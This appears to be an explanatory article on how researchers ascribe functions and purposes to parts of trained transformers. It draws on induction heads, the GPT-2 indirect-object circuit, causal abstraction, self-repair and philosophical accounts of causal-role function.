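# Functional and purposive readings of trained neural networks

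## Describing a trained network by prediction, by function and by purpose

Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour comes from very large tables of numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, rather than engineers writing them by hand, by adjusting them a little at a time until the program does well on a set of examples. The finished network has internal structure that nobody designed, and the researchers who study it often describe it in the words people use for organs and tools. They say, for example, that one part is for copying, that another represents the board, or that the system is trying to win.

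A *predictive description* of a network records which inputs, internal states and outputs go together, without ascribing a function to any part. A *functional reading* ascribes a role to a part of the network. A *purposive reading* ascribes a goal to the network as a whole and treats its outputs as means to that goal. All three can concern the same few numbers inside the same program, and the differences are easiest to see in one small component.

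### Weights, activations and attention heads

The adjustable numbers are the network's *weights*, which stay fixed while the network runs. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes between input and output, and they change with every input. Most of the examples below come from language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017.

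A transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats these vectors as a shared channel called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in, so the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. These additions come from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately, and *attention heads*, which move information from one position to another.

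The head does this in two steps. From the vector at each position *i* it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all much shorter than the original. It then compares the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one:

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head averages the value vectors using these attention weights, multiplies the average by another table of weights and adds the product to the residual stream at position *i*. Where the head takes information from is therefore computed separately from what information it moves. After the last layer, the network converts each position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

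### Training

Training starts from random weights and a large body of text. The *training loss* measures how badly the network predicts that text:

L(θ) = −average of log p(next token | earlier tokens; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together. A network that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 on that token; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.61. *Gradient descent* lowers the average. It works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, collects these slopes in the gradient ∇L, and moves every weight a small step in the downhill direction:

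θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The step size η is a small number that the engineers choose. With η at 0.01, a weight whose slope is 0.2 falls by 0.002, and a weight whose slope is zero does not change. In practice engineers estimate the gradient from a small batch of text at each step, refine the rule in various ways, and repeat it many times. Later stages of training often replace next-token error with another *training objective*, such as a reward for answers that people prefer, but the weights still change by small steps of this kind. The rule has terms for weights, slopes and a step size, but none for heads, copying or the job of any part of the network.

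### The induction head

Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, small enough to analyse from their weights. In the two-layer models they found heads that complete repeated sequences. Given A B … A, these heads raise the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues called them induction heads because the pattern resembles a simple inductive inference (B came after A last time, so B will probably come after A again). *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that these are ordinary attention heads; the architecture does not distinguish them from other heads in advance.

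An example is the string A B C A, with the network about to predict the fifth token. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* puts most of its attention weight, at every position, on the position just before, and adds a trace of that earlier token to the current vector. Position 2 now carries "B, preceded by A", position 3 carries "C, preceded by B", and position 4 carries "A, preceded by C". In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, A, and its keys from the traces left by the previous-token head. The query matches the key at position 2 because the token before that position is A. If the match scores 6 and the other three positions score 0 (invented numbers), position 2 gets an attention weight of about 0.99. The value at position 2 carries the identity of its token, B, and the head's output raises the logit of B.

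Elhage and colleagues call the one-step shift of the keys the central trick. The need for this shift also explains why a standard one-layer model never develops such heads. The vector for B contains no sign that A came before it until an earlier layer has moved information from A to B. The two heads together form a *circuit*, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a subgraph of the network's computation whose parts jointly contribute to some behaviour.

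The weights of larger models are much harder to read, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour instead. An induction head is any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the attended token's logit (copying). The test is hard because the tokens are random, so statistics about which words usually follow others don't help.

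### Four claims about one head

Someone who has found an induction head in a model might go on to say any of the following:

1. The head's activity predicts the output.
2. The output depends on the head.
3. The head is there to copy, and it fails if it does not.
4. The model is trying to continue the pattern.

The claim about prediction needs only observation. A standard way to collect the evidence is to feed the model N random tokens twice over and compute an induction score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula

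I = (1 / (N−1)) Σ a(i, i−N+1), summed over i from N+1 to 2N−1,

which is the average attention weight that the head puts, during the second pass, on the token that came next during the first. With A B C D E repeated, the second A stands at position 6 and the formula picks out position 2, where B is. The scores can be very high. The top heads in eight small open models reached between 0.869 and 0.978 in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), where a random head would score about 0.011. An observer who watches such a head can often forecast the next token from the position it attends to.

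That forecast could be excellent even if nothing downstream used the head's output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this kind of case to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it. Their comparison is about probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations, but the warning also applies to attention scores.

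Dependence is a stronger claim because it covers situations that would not arise on their own. If the output depends on the head, then an *intervention* on the head should change the output. Researchers test this by removing the head's contribution (ablation) or replacing it with its value from a different input (patching), then comparing the outputs. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, though none on their full-scale models. In their small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the advantage in predicting late tokens over early ones. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), silencing the 16 strongest induction heads of a Pythia model reduced accuracy on combinations already shown in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.26 in one comparison and from 0.81 to 0.56 in another.

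How important a head appears depends on what is measured. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. Removing the function-vector heads hurt performance more on tasks given by a few examples, while removing the induction heads hurt the prediction of late tokens more. Copying also depends on parts other than the induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* found that removing the whole MLP block in the same layer as the top induction head hurt copying at least as much as removing the head. In the smallest model, its copying measure fell by 2.16 when the block was removed and by 1.41 when the head was removed. Nobody would conclude from that figure that the MLP block is *for* copying, so a philosopher who takes a part's function to be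 its contribution to some capacity of the whole, its *causal-role function*, has to specify which kinds of contribution count.

Saying that the head is there to copy makes two further claims. The first is that the model has such a head because heads like it copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate module for copying. They copied better than ordinary models of the same size, and on one test they had 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. Training thus produced fewer copying heads when another component did the copying, as one would expect if copying explains why the heads exist.

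The other commitment is a standard of failure, which counting heads does not supply. A flood with an open ditch to run through cuts no new channel, but a channel that silts up has not failed at anything. Olsson and colleagues report a case where the verdict depends on the standard. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". As induction heads form during training, the models get worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they now expect "Dursley" again. The heads failed on this token if their job is to lower the loss, but did it perfectly if their job is to copy what came next last time. The record of activations and ablations is the same either way. The behavioural definition does not help either, since a head that stopped copying random sequences would no longer count as an induction head. An induction head can be broken only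 if something other than its present performance fixes what it is supposed to do. The usual candidate is history. On the *selected-effects* account, a part's function is the effect for which some past process of selection kept it.

The claim that the model is trying to continue the pattern is about the whole network rather than the head. Trying implies some flexibility. An agent that is trying to get home takes another road when the usual one is closed, because that road also leads home. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim, which looks a little like finding another means to the same end. But the two routes work in parallel and independently, so the paraphrase may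 be only what the concept-level heads were already contributing, now without the other heads' influence. A paraphrase also does not continue the original sequence of tokens. It reaches the same end only if the end is described as conveying the same content, and the ablation gives no reason to prefer that description to the literal one.

Each claim commits a speaker to more than the one before, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. An attention head might be for copying even in a model so damaged that no output depends on the head, much as a stopped heart is still for pumping blood. A model might also pursue a goal without any single head having a job of its own.

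### Three senses of "function"

Some of the disagreement about these claims comes from the word "function". In mathematics, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. The whole network is a function because it maps texts to probabilities, and each head is one because it maps one set of vectors to another. In this sense every part of every network has a function, even in a network with random weights, and stating that function does not describe a role or job. Millière and Buckner point out that one could in principle write out a language model as a single composite function and still have no explanation of its behaviour in a given context.

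A mapping also doesn't specify how the system carries it out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a common reason for looking inside models. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, an early language model, of a second way to build an induction head, in which the earlier head passes along the *position* of the previous A and the later head shifts that position forward by one. *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) demonstrated the point in a much simpler setting, with 10,000 networks of two neurons and four weights each, trained to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) by time 10. Some settled at a fixed point near the target, some entered a loop that passed close to the target, and some passed through it and decayed to zero. The loss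 depended only on the state at time 10, so it did not favor any of these solutions.

The causal role of a part is what it does within the larger system. For example, the previous-token head supplies the shifted keys, and the induction head uses them to raise a logit. Working researchers mostly need this sense of "function". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the standard procedure as splitting a network into parts, forming hypotheses about their functional roles, and testing those hypotheses. One part can have several causal roles, each of which counts as a function in this sense. Olsson and colleagues examined a head in a 40-layer model that copies random sequences and also matches lines of text by category (a month with an animal, a colour with a fruit), with about 65 per cent of its attention on correct earlier examples.

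A part's purpose includes only some of what it does, and the rest is incidental. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but they are only *for* pumping. Ordinary technical writing does not consistently separate purpose from causal role. Olsson and colleagues write of "a circuit whose function is to look back over the sequence", which could describe what the circuit does or what its job is. Turner and colleagues use Aristotle's four causes to ask what a trained network's solution consists in, and they list the task as its final cause, or purpose. They chose the task in their experiments themselves. To measure purpose, they used the network's responses to unexpected inputs as a proxy, which makes purpose a matter of prediction again.

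The dispute is over what a functional or purposive reading adds to a description that already predicts well, and what evidence would justify the addition. On one view, it adds only convenience. Others hold that a part's function is its causal role, which interventions can establish but which does not determine what would count as failure. A third view is that training supplies a standard of failure, because gradient descent selects parts for their effects somewhat as natural selection does. Critics of this view doubt that the resemblance is close enough, and point out that some structure is a side effect of training or is left without a use. Still others attribute the purposes to the people who design, deploy and use a system. The same disagreement arises over what internal states represent, because teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying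 information about. Some philosophers and researchers ascribe goals to any system whose behaviour they best predict that way, while others want evidence of a particular kind of internal organisation.

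## What a part contributes to what the network does

Each worker on an assembly line has a task, and anyone who knows the tasks and their order can explain how the line makes its product. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) takes this kind of explanation as its model for how scientists talk about functions. A worker's function on the line is whichever of his abilities the explanation has to mention.

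Cummins turns the idea into a definition. A component x has the function of doing F in a system S, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity to do G, exactly when

1. x is able to do F in S, and
2. A adequately explains how S is able to do G, partly by appealing to x's ability to do F.

The heart has the function of pumping relative to the usual analysis of how the circulatory system delivers oxygen, because hearts can pump and the analysis appeals to their pumping. The history of hearts is irrelevant. Cummins was arguing against philosophers who thought that a part's function explains why the part is there. He points out that a hollow in a rock may have the function of holding holy water even if a glacier formed it. On his view, a part's function helps to explain something the larger system can do, so a causal-role function does not explain why a model has a certain head.

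Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, accepts the definition but finds it vague about what an analysis must contain. In the cases that interest him, an analysis describes a mechanism, meaning a set of parts whose activities, arranged in space and time, together produce what the system does. Stirring a glass of gin does not change its volume, so explaining the volume requires no mechanism, whereas a heart and a kidney cannot trade places. A part's role is its place in the arrangement, which Craver distinguishes from what the part does by itself. A spark plug by itself makes sparks, but its role in the engine also involves the fuel, the cylinder and the timing. Transformers have this kind of arrangement. A head can use only what earlier layers have written, which fixes an order, and token positions work something like locations in space.

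Researchers who ascribe functions to parts of networks seldom discuss definitions, but their evidence fits this one. The same is true in neuroscience. Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, goes through six textbook criteria for calling a chemical a neurotransmitter. For example, the sending cell has to make the chemical and release enough of it, and applying the chemical from outside has to affect the receiving cell as the sending cell's own release does. None of the six concerns how the cell came to make the chemical. Circuit studies of language models also look for parts in the right place with the right effects.

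### A circuit for the indirect object

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

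These figures describe the capacity that the analysis has to explain, and another measure would describe a slightly different one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task to study the same model's errors, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent, presumably because the right name there has to rank above every other token, not just above one other name.

A simple procedure would solve the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues trace something close to this through 26 heads, which they sort into seven classes. In the example sentence, the classes work as follows (the S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John).

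| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | Copy information about "John" one step forward |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Write down where "John" stood before |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Supply the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition | "to" | second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
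| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | "to" | varies | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Their method, *path patching*, replaces a head's activation only along a chosen route, such as the direct path from the head to the logits. This excludes effects that run through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name repeated and none was the clear answer.

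Patching the direct route to the logits identified a few late heads. Patching three of them lowered the logit difference, so they raise it in the intact model. On average, these three heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names directly through the heads' weights. The same name was among the top five output tokens in more than 95 per cent of samples, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They therefore called the heads name movers. Two other heads gave the same results with the sign reversed.

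Wang and colleagues next tried to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head's attention from the word "to" depends partly on its query at that position, so they patched the paths into that query and found four heads that influenced it. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The four heads put about half of their attention on the second "John", where the duplicate-token and induction heads have already written their output.

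The duplicate-token and induction heads could have been supplying the name "John", as a word to avoid, or the position where "John" first appeared. To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs that these heads produce on altered sentences. When the alteration changed the position, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the amount it fell when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. When the alteration changed the names but kept the position, it fell by less than 8 per cent of that amount. These heads therefore supply a pointer to a place in the text.

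The induction heads illustrate Craver's distinction between a part's activity by itself and its role in a mechanism. At the second "John" they attend to "went", the token that followed the first "John", just as induction heads do on repeated random text. But raising the logit of "went" would not help identify the indirect object. The circuit instead uses the information about where "John" appeared before, so the heads have a new role in this mechanism even though their activity is familiar. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce this information.

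### Checking the circuit against the network

A list of heads with plausible jobs could still leave out much of what the network does. To test for this, let M be the whole model and C the circuit, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when C works alone. Making it work alone means knocking out every head outside C, which Wang and colleagues did by replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. (Setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the average value.)

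*Faithfulness* compares the circuit's performance with the model's. The model scored 3.56 and the gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K. This matters because networks can be redundant. If a network has two separate routes to an answer and the circuit includes only one, the circuit can be perfectly faithful, but removing that route from both makes the circuit fail while the model still works. There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore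 incomplete, and Wang and colleagues say that it fails their hardest tests.

*Minimality* tests whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v as well as K produces a substantial change, |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|, compared with removing K alone. For every head, this change was at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

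Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its overall score differed from the model's by 0.1, a smaller gap than the full circuit's, but removing random components easily showed that it was incomplete. Someone who checked only whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour would have chosen the less complete circuit.

All of these tests left the MLPs in place. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first destroyed performance. These MLPs have no role in the analysis, so they have no function relative to it, however much the output depends on them. The same is true of the MLP block whose removal hurt copying at least as much as removing an induction head did. A fuller analysis might give such parts a specific role, or treat them as conditions the heads need to work at all, as a heart needs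 oxygen.

The analysis did suggest where the model would go wrong. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the circuit behaves on them.

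### From decodable information to a causal role

Wang and colleagues had to rule out a rival account of what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on before they could say what those heads do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often skip this step. It distinguishes information that can be decoded from information that the network uses, and causal relevance from causal role.

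Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. In the example sentence, a probe on the final vector might well recover that John gave a *drink*, even though that makes no difference to whether the network predicts "Mary" next. Hu and colleagues cite two results from 2021. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task does not require them, and Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode the category of an object someone sees from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

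To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to selectively change or erase it and see whether later computation changes as expected. Removing a whole head is a less specific test, since it erases everything the head writes. If performance drops, the head was causally relevant, but it might have supplied the answer, affected where later heads attend, or merely kept the activations in a range that later layers can handle.

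A claim about a part's causal role says which operation the part performs. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the operation in advance and derive predictions from it, including predictions about what should *not* change. The evidence that the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit pass on a position is good because it shows both what changes the result and what doesn't. Changing the position had nearly the full effect, and changing the names had almost none. If the heads had been passing on the name, the results should have been reversed.

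### Causal abstraction

The same reasoning can test a whole algorithm at once. Cummins requires an analysis that "adequately" explains the capacity. *Causal abstraction*, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, gives that word a precise meaning for algorithms. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and says which part of the network carries each one. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network always have matching results.

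Take a network that adds three digits X, Y and Z. One hypothesis is that it computes X + Y, stores the sum at a location L in its activations, and then adds Z. Another is that it stores Y + Z at L and then adds X. Both algorithms give the right answer for every input, so the network's outputs are not enough to tell which hypothesis is right.

An intervention can. Run the network on (4, 7, 5) and record the activation at L. Then run it on (1, 2, 3), replace the activation at L with the recorded one, and let the rest of the computation continue. In the algorithm, the matching intervention sets S to 4 + 7 = 11, so the output should be 11 + 3 = 14. Other hypotheses about L give other numbers:

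| If L carries | The output should be |
|---|---|
| X + Y | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| Y + Z | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| X only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| the finished sum | 16 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 |

Ablating L would probably have changed the output in each of the first four cases, so it would have shown that L was causally relevant but not which of the four was true.

Let τ be the rule that translates activations at L into values of S. For every pair of inputs, the patched network must produce the same output as the algorithm with S set to the value that τ assigns to the recorded activation. With three digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. Researchers working on larger problems test a sample of pairs and report how often the outputs match.

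The translation has to be reasonably simple. A sufficiently complicated τ could do the arithmetic itself, and the researcher would attribute to the network an algorithm that they had built into the translation. Even with simple translations, more than one algorithm or circuit may fit the same behaviour. The position test in Wang and colleagues' study is an intervention of the same type, but it covers only one link in their circuit, so it does not show that GPT-2 small carries out the whole three-step procedure.

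### Self-repair

Much of the evidence for causal roles comes from removing parts, but the results can be confusing in language models because other parts may compensate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads now accounted for most of the direct effect on the logits. Four of them closely resembled name movers, and the other four had their own attention patterns. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

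Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's *direct effect* is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing later reacts to the head, removing it should lower the logit by exactly that amount, and any difference counts as self-repair:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

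Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On a million tokens of text, Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in the model Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, as did many in models of other families and sizes. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

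Some of this compensation comes from layer normalisation rather than from a substitute component. Just before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head tends to make the vector smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger, including other components' existing support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda give around 30 per cent as a rough indication of this effect, though they describe the figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair.

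Other compensation comes from neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components have written. Suppose a head's direct effect is to add 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In more than 40 per cent of the cases that Rushing and Nanda examined for one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

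A small effect after removal is therefore weak evidence that a head had a small role. Cummins similarly notes that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, although the right one could manage alone. A large effect can mislead too. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finches, whose song breaks down when experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream. An ablation shows what the rest of the system does without the part. Inferring what the part was doing takes further argument. Ablations may also push a network into internal states that no input could produce, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally operates.

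Rushing and Nanda do not think this ruins circuit research. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so researchers will often still identify them despite large errors in measuring their effects. They also have the impression that induction and previous-token heads show little self-repair. The risk of error is greatest for borderline heads and on narrow tasks where compensation may be complete.

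The name "self-repair" suggests a purpose, and Rushing and Nanda say that they first assumed the models were repairing themselves intentionally. They now warn that much of the effect may be a by-product of other mechanisms. The backup heads, for example, sometimes move names on more general text even when the model is undamaged. One explanation is that several heads respond to the same signal that a name is needed. The earliest head usually acts on the signal, which removes the need, and a later head acts only if the signal is still there. "Backup" would then describe how these heads behave in one task after one kind of damage. They have a backup function relative to an analysis of how the model compensates for losing its name movers, but not relative to an analysis of how the intact model completes the sentence about Mary and John.

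### Who chooses the capacity

Many philosophers think that if functions change with the analysis, too many things count as functions. A heart pumps blood, but it also makes a thumping noise. If a part's function is whatever helps to explain some capacity, someone explaining the noise of the circulatory system can say that the heart has the function of thumping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* adds the example of a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve.

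Cummins discusses the noise example and replies that analysing a capacity is worthwhile to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind from it, and that the parts are organised in a complex way. Explaining a noise by smaller noises achieves very little. The indirect-object circuit meets these criteria much better, because matching, pointing and copying are each simpler than identifying an indirect object, and they achieve it only in the right order. Explaining a model's capacity to favour the word "the" by twenty neurons that each favour "the" a little would be closer to the noise case. Cummins concedes that the difference is one of degree, which he says "may be philosophically disappointing" but cannot be avoided.

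On his test, the heart's sound can still have a function in some systems. A physician listening to a patient's chest relies on a fairly complex arrangement in which the sound carries information about the valves to a trained listener. Huneman notes in *Weak Realism in the Etiological Theory of Functions* that making noise is a function in the system of patient and physician, though not in the organism. He takes this to be a real difference from the selected-effects account, on which a side effect remains a side effect regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

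Craver accepts the consequence in *Functions and Mechanisms*, where he describes the causal structure of the world as purposeless and traces functions to observers' decisions about which behaviour is worth explaining. The behaviour need not be useful to the system, since heart disease has mechanisms too. But the observer's choice of behaviour doesn't determine the correct explanation. Wang and colleagues chose to explain how GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object, and whether changing the position or the names would lower the logit difference then depended on the network.

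The negative name movers show that a head's contribution depends on which capacity is being explained. They lower the logit of the right name, so they are a hindrance in an analysis of how the model finds that name. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model to hedge, because confident mistakes produce a high loss. If so, the same heads contribute to the model's capacity to keep its average loss low. An analysis of why the model makes errors when both names repeat might find that the S-inhibition heads contribute to those errors, since they then attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". These analyses do not contradict each other, but a description of a head's function is incomplete unless it names the capacity.

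If functions depend on a perspective, philosophers who want mechanisms to be independent of observers have a problem, because mechanists identify a mechanism by what it does and its parts by what they contribute. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that the levels into which mechanisms divide a system must then depend on a perspective too. Applied to GPT-2 small, this means that the 26 heads form a unit only for someone interested in indirect objects, and that the network's weights do not mark them off from the other 118.

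### Parts that fail

The other well-known objection is that Cummins's definition doesn't allow for malfunction. It requires that a component be able to do F, so a part that cannot do F does not have that function. Yet biologists say that a malformed heart is supposed to pump and fails to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to Karen Neander, who concludes that biology needs another notion of function. Her *Functional analysis and the species design* (2017) argues that even physiologists, whose work seems to suit Cummins's account best, rely on a notion of normal function when they explain how bodies and brains operate.

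Some defenders of causal roles accept the result. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins agrees that a part which can no longer play its causal role has lost the function. Davies (2001) goes further and denies that natural traits can malfunction. He suggests that people call a heart defective because similar hearts have led them to expect it to pump. Amundson and Lauder (1994) argue more narrowly that calling a malformed organ a "heart" does not by itself imply a function that the organ fails to perform, because anatomists can classify it by its structure and ancestry.

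Anatomy is less help in identifying types of attention head. Name movers, like induction heads, are ordinary heads that researchers identify by what they do. If a retrained copy of the model had no head that moved names, researchers could not point to any head as a defective name mover. Even in a single model that someone has damaged, saying that head 9 in layer 9 "used to be a name mover" describes a change without establishing that the head has failed.

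Another reply tries to base a standard on typical behaviour. Rubner, in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, defines an item's function as a typical way in which items of its type contribute to an activity of a larger system. A heart that does not pump is then dysfunctional, because hearts typically do. For a network, one could establish what is typical by looking at the same head over many inputs, or at similar heads in many models. A name mover typically raises the score of the right name, but on sentences that repeat both names it may raise the score of the wrong one. That behaviour is unusual but not necessarily a fault, since the head may still be copying whatever it attends to, as it always does. And if most sentences in the test set repeated both names, the wrong answer could become the typical one.

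Wang and colleagues count "John" as an error by the standard of the task they chose. They can measure how much each head helps or hinders the model in meeting that standard, and they need no other to explain how the model completes these sentences. Someone who thinks a head can fail by a standard independent of the investigator's question has to find that standard outside the causal-role analysis, in the history of training or in the intentions of the people who build and use the model.

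## Whether a functional reading says more than a good prediction

Causal-role functions require neither a history of selection nor anyone's intentions, so they are among the least demanding functions that people ascribe to parts of a network. One can still doubt that they add anything to an accurate account of the network's outputs. Someone who knows the slope and intercept of a straight line fitted to a cloud of points can predict a height at any position without asking what the slope is for.

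On the *deflationary view*, a trained network is a fitted function, like a line fitted to data but with far more adjustable numbers. "Name mover" is then a convenient label for a regularity in how outputs depend on inputs, as "steep" is for a line with a large slope.

The view gets its support from how much researchers already know about any network they study. In most sciences, people posit hidden parts because they cannot predict well without them. Biologists used genes to predict the results of crossing plants decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. A network's weights, by contrast, are all in a file, and anyone who runs the network gets its exact output. A functional reading cannot predict the outputs better than that, and it usually does worse. Wang and colleagues' circuit, for example, lost some of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Its only advantages over the full set of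 weights are that it is shorter and easier to think about.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reject what they call the classical view of machine learning, that models use training data to form predictions about new cases. They cite Andrews (2023) for a statement of this view. They argue that if models did only this, the claim that a circuit matches a model could only be a claim about the statistics of behaviour.

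A milder version of this view has support among people who study circuits. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability work by its success on practical tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal, not by measures of internal structure. Someone who follows that advice can still think that heads have roles, but won't use those roles to judge whether the research succeeded. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen similarly thinks that a theory in physics can be good because it fits the observations, whether or not its hidden entities exist.

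### Interventions and unfamiliar inputs

The main reply is that two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ inside. For example, only an intervention can distinguish the two algorithms for adding three digits, one of which computes X + Y first and the other Y + Z. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate *behavioural faithfulness*, the match in outputs that Wang and colleagues measured, from *explanatory faithfulness*. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate states it specifies match the model's activations at each layer, over some range of inputs.

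A deflationist can answer that the weights also determine the results of interventions, since a network with one activation replaced is just another program that anyone can run. This is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a complete trace of the calculation is a formal proof that a given input produces a given output, but they deny that it is a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A functional reading clearly provides more information than a summary of inputs and outputs. The remaining dispute is over whether a short description of the internal workings adds anything to the full one.

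The short description is useful in practice partly because nobody can run a network on every input. A record of past behaviour either leaves out large parts of the possible inputs or lumps them together, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it is a poor guide to unusual cases. A functional reading gives some idea of what to expect in those cases. For example, Wang and colleagues correctly inferred from their circuit that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 small to make errors.

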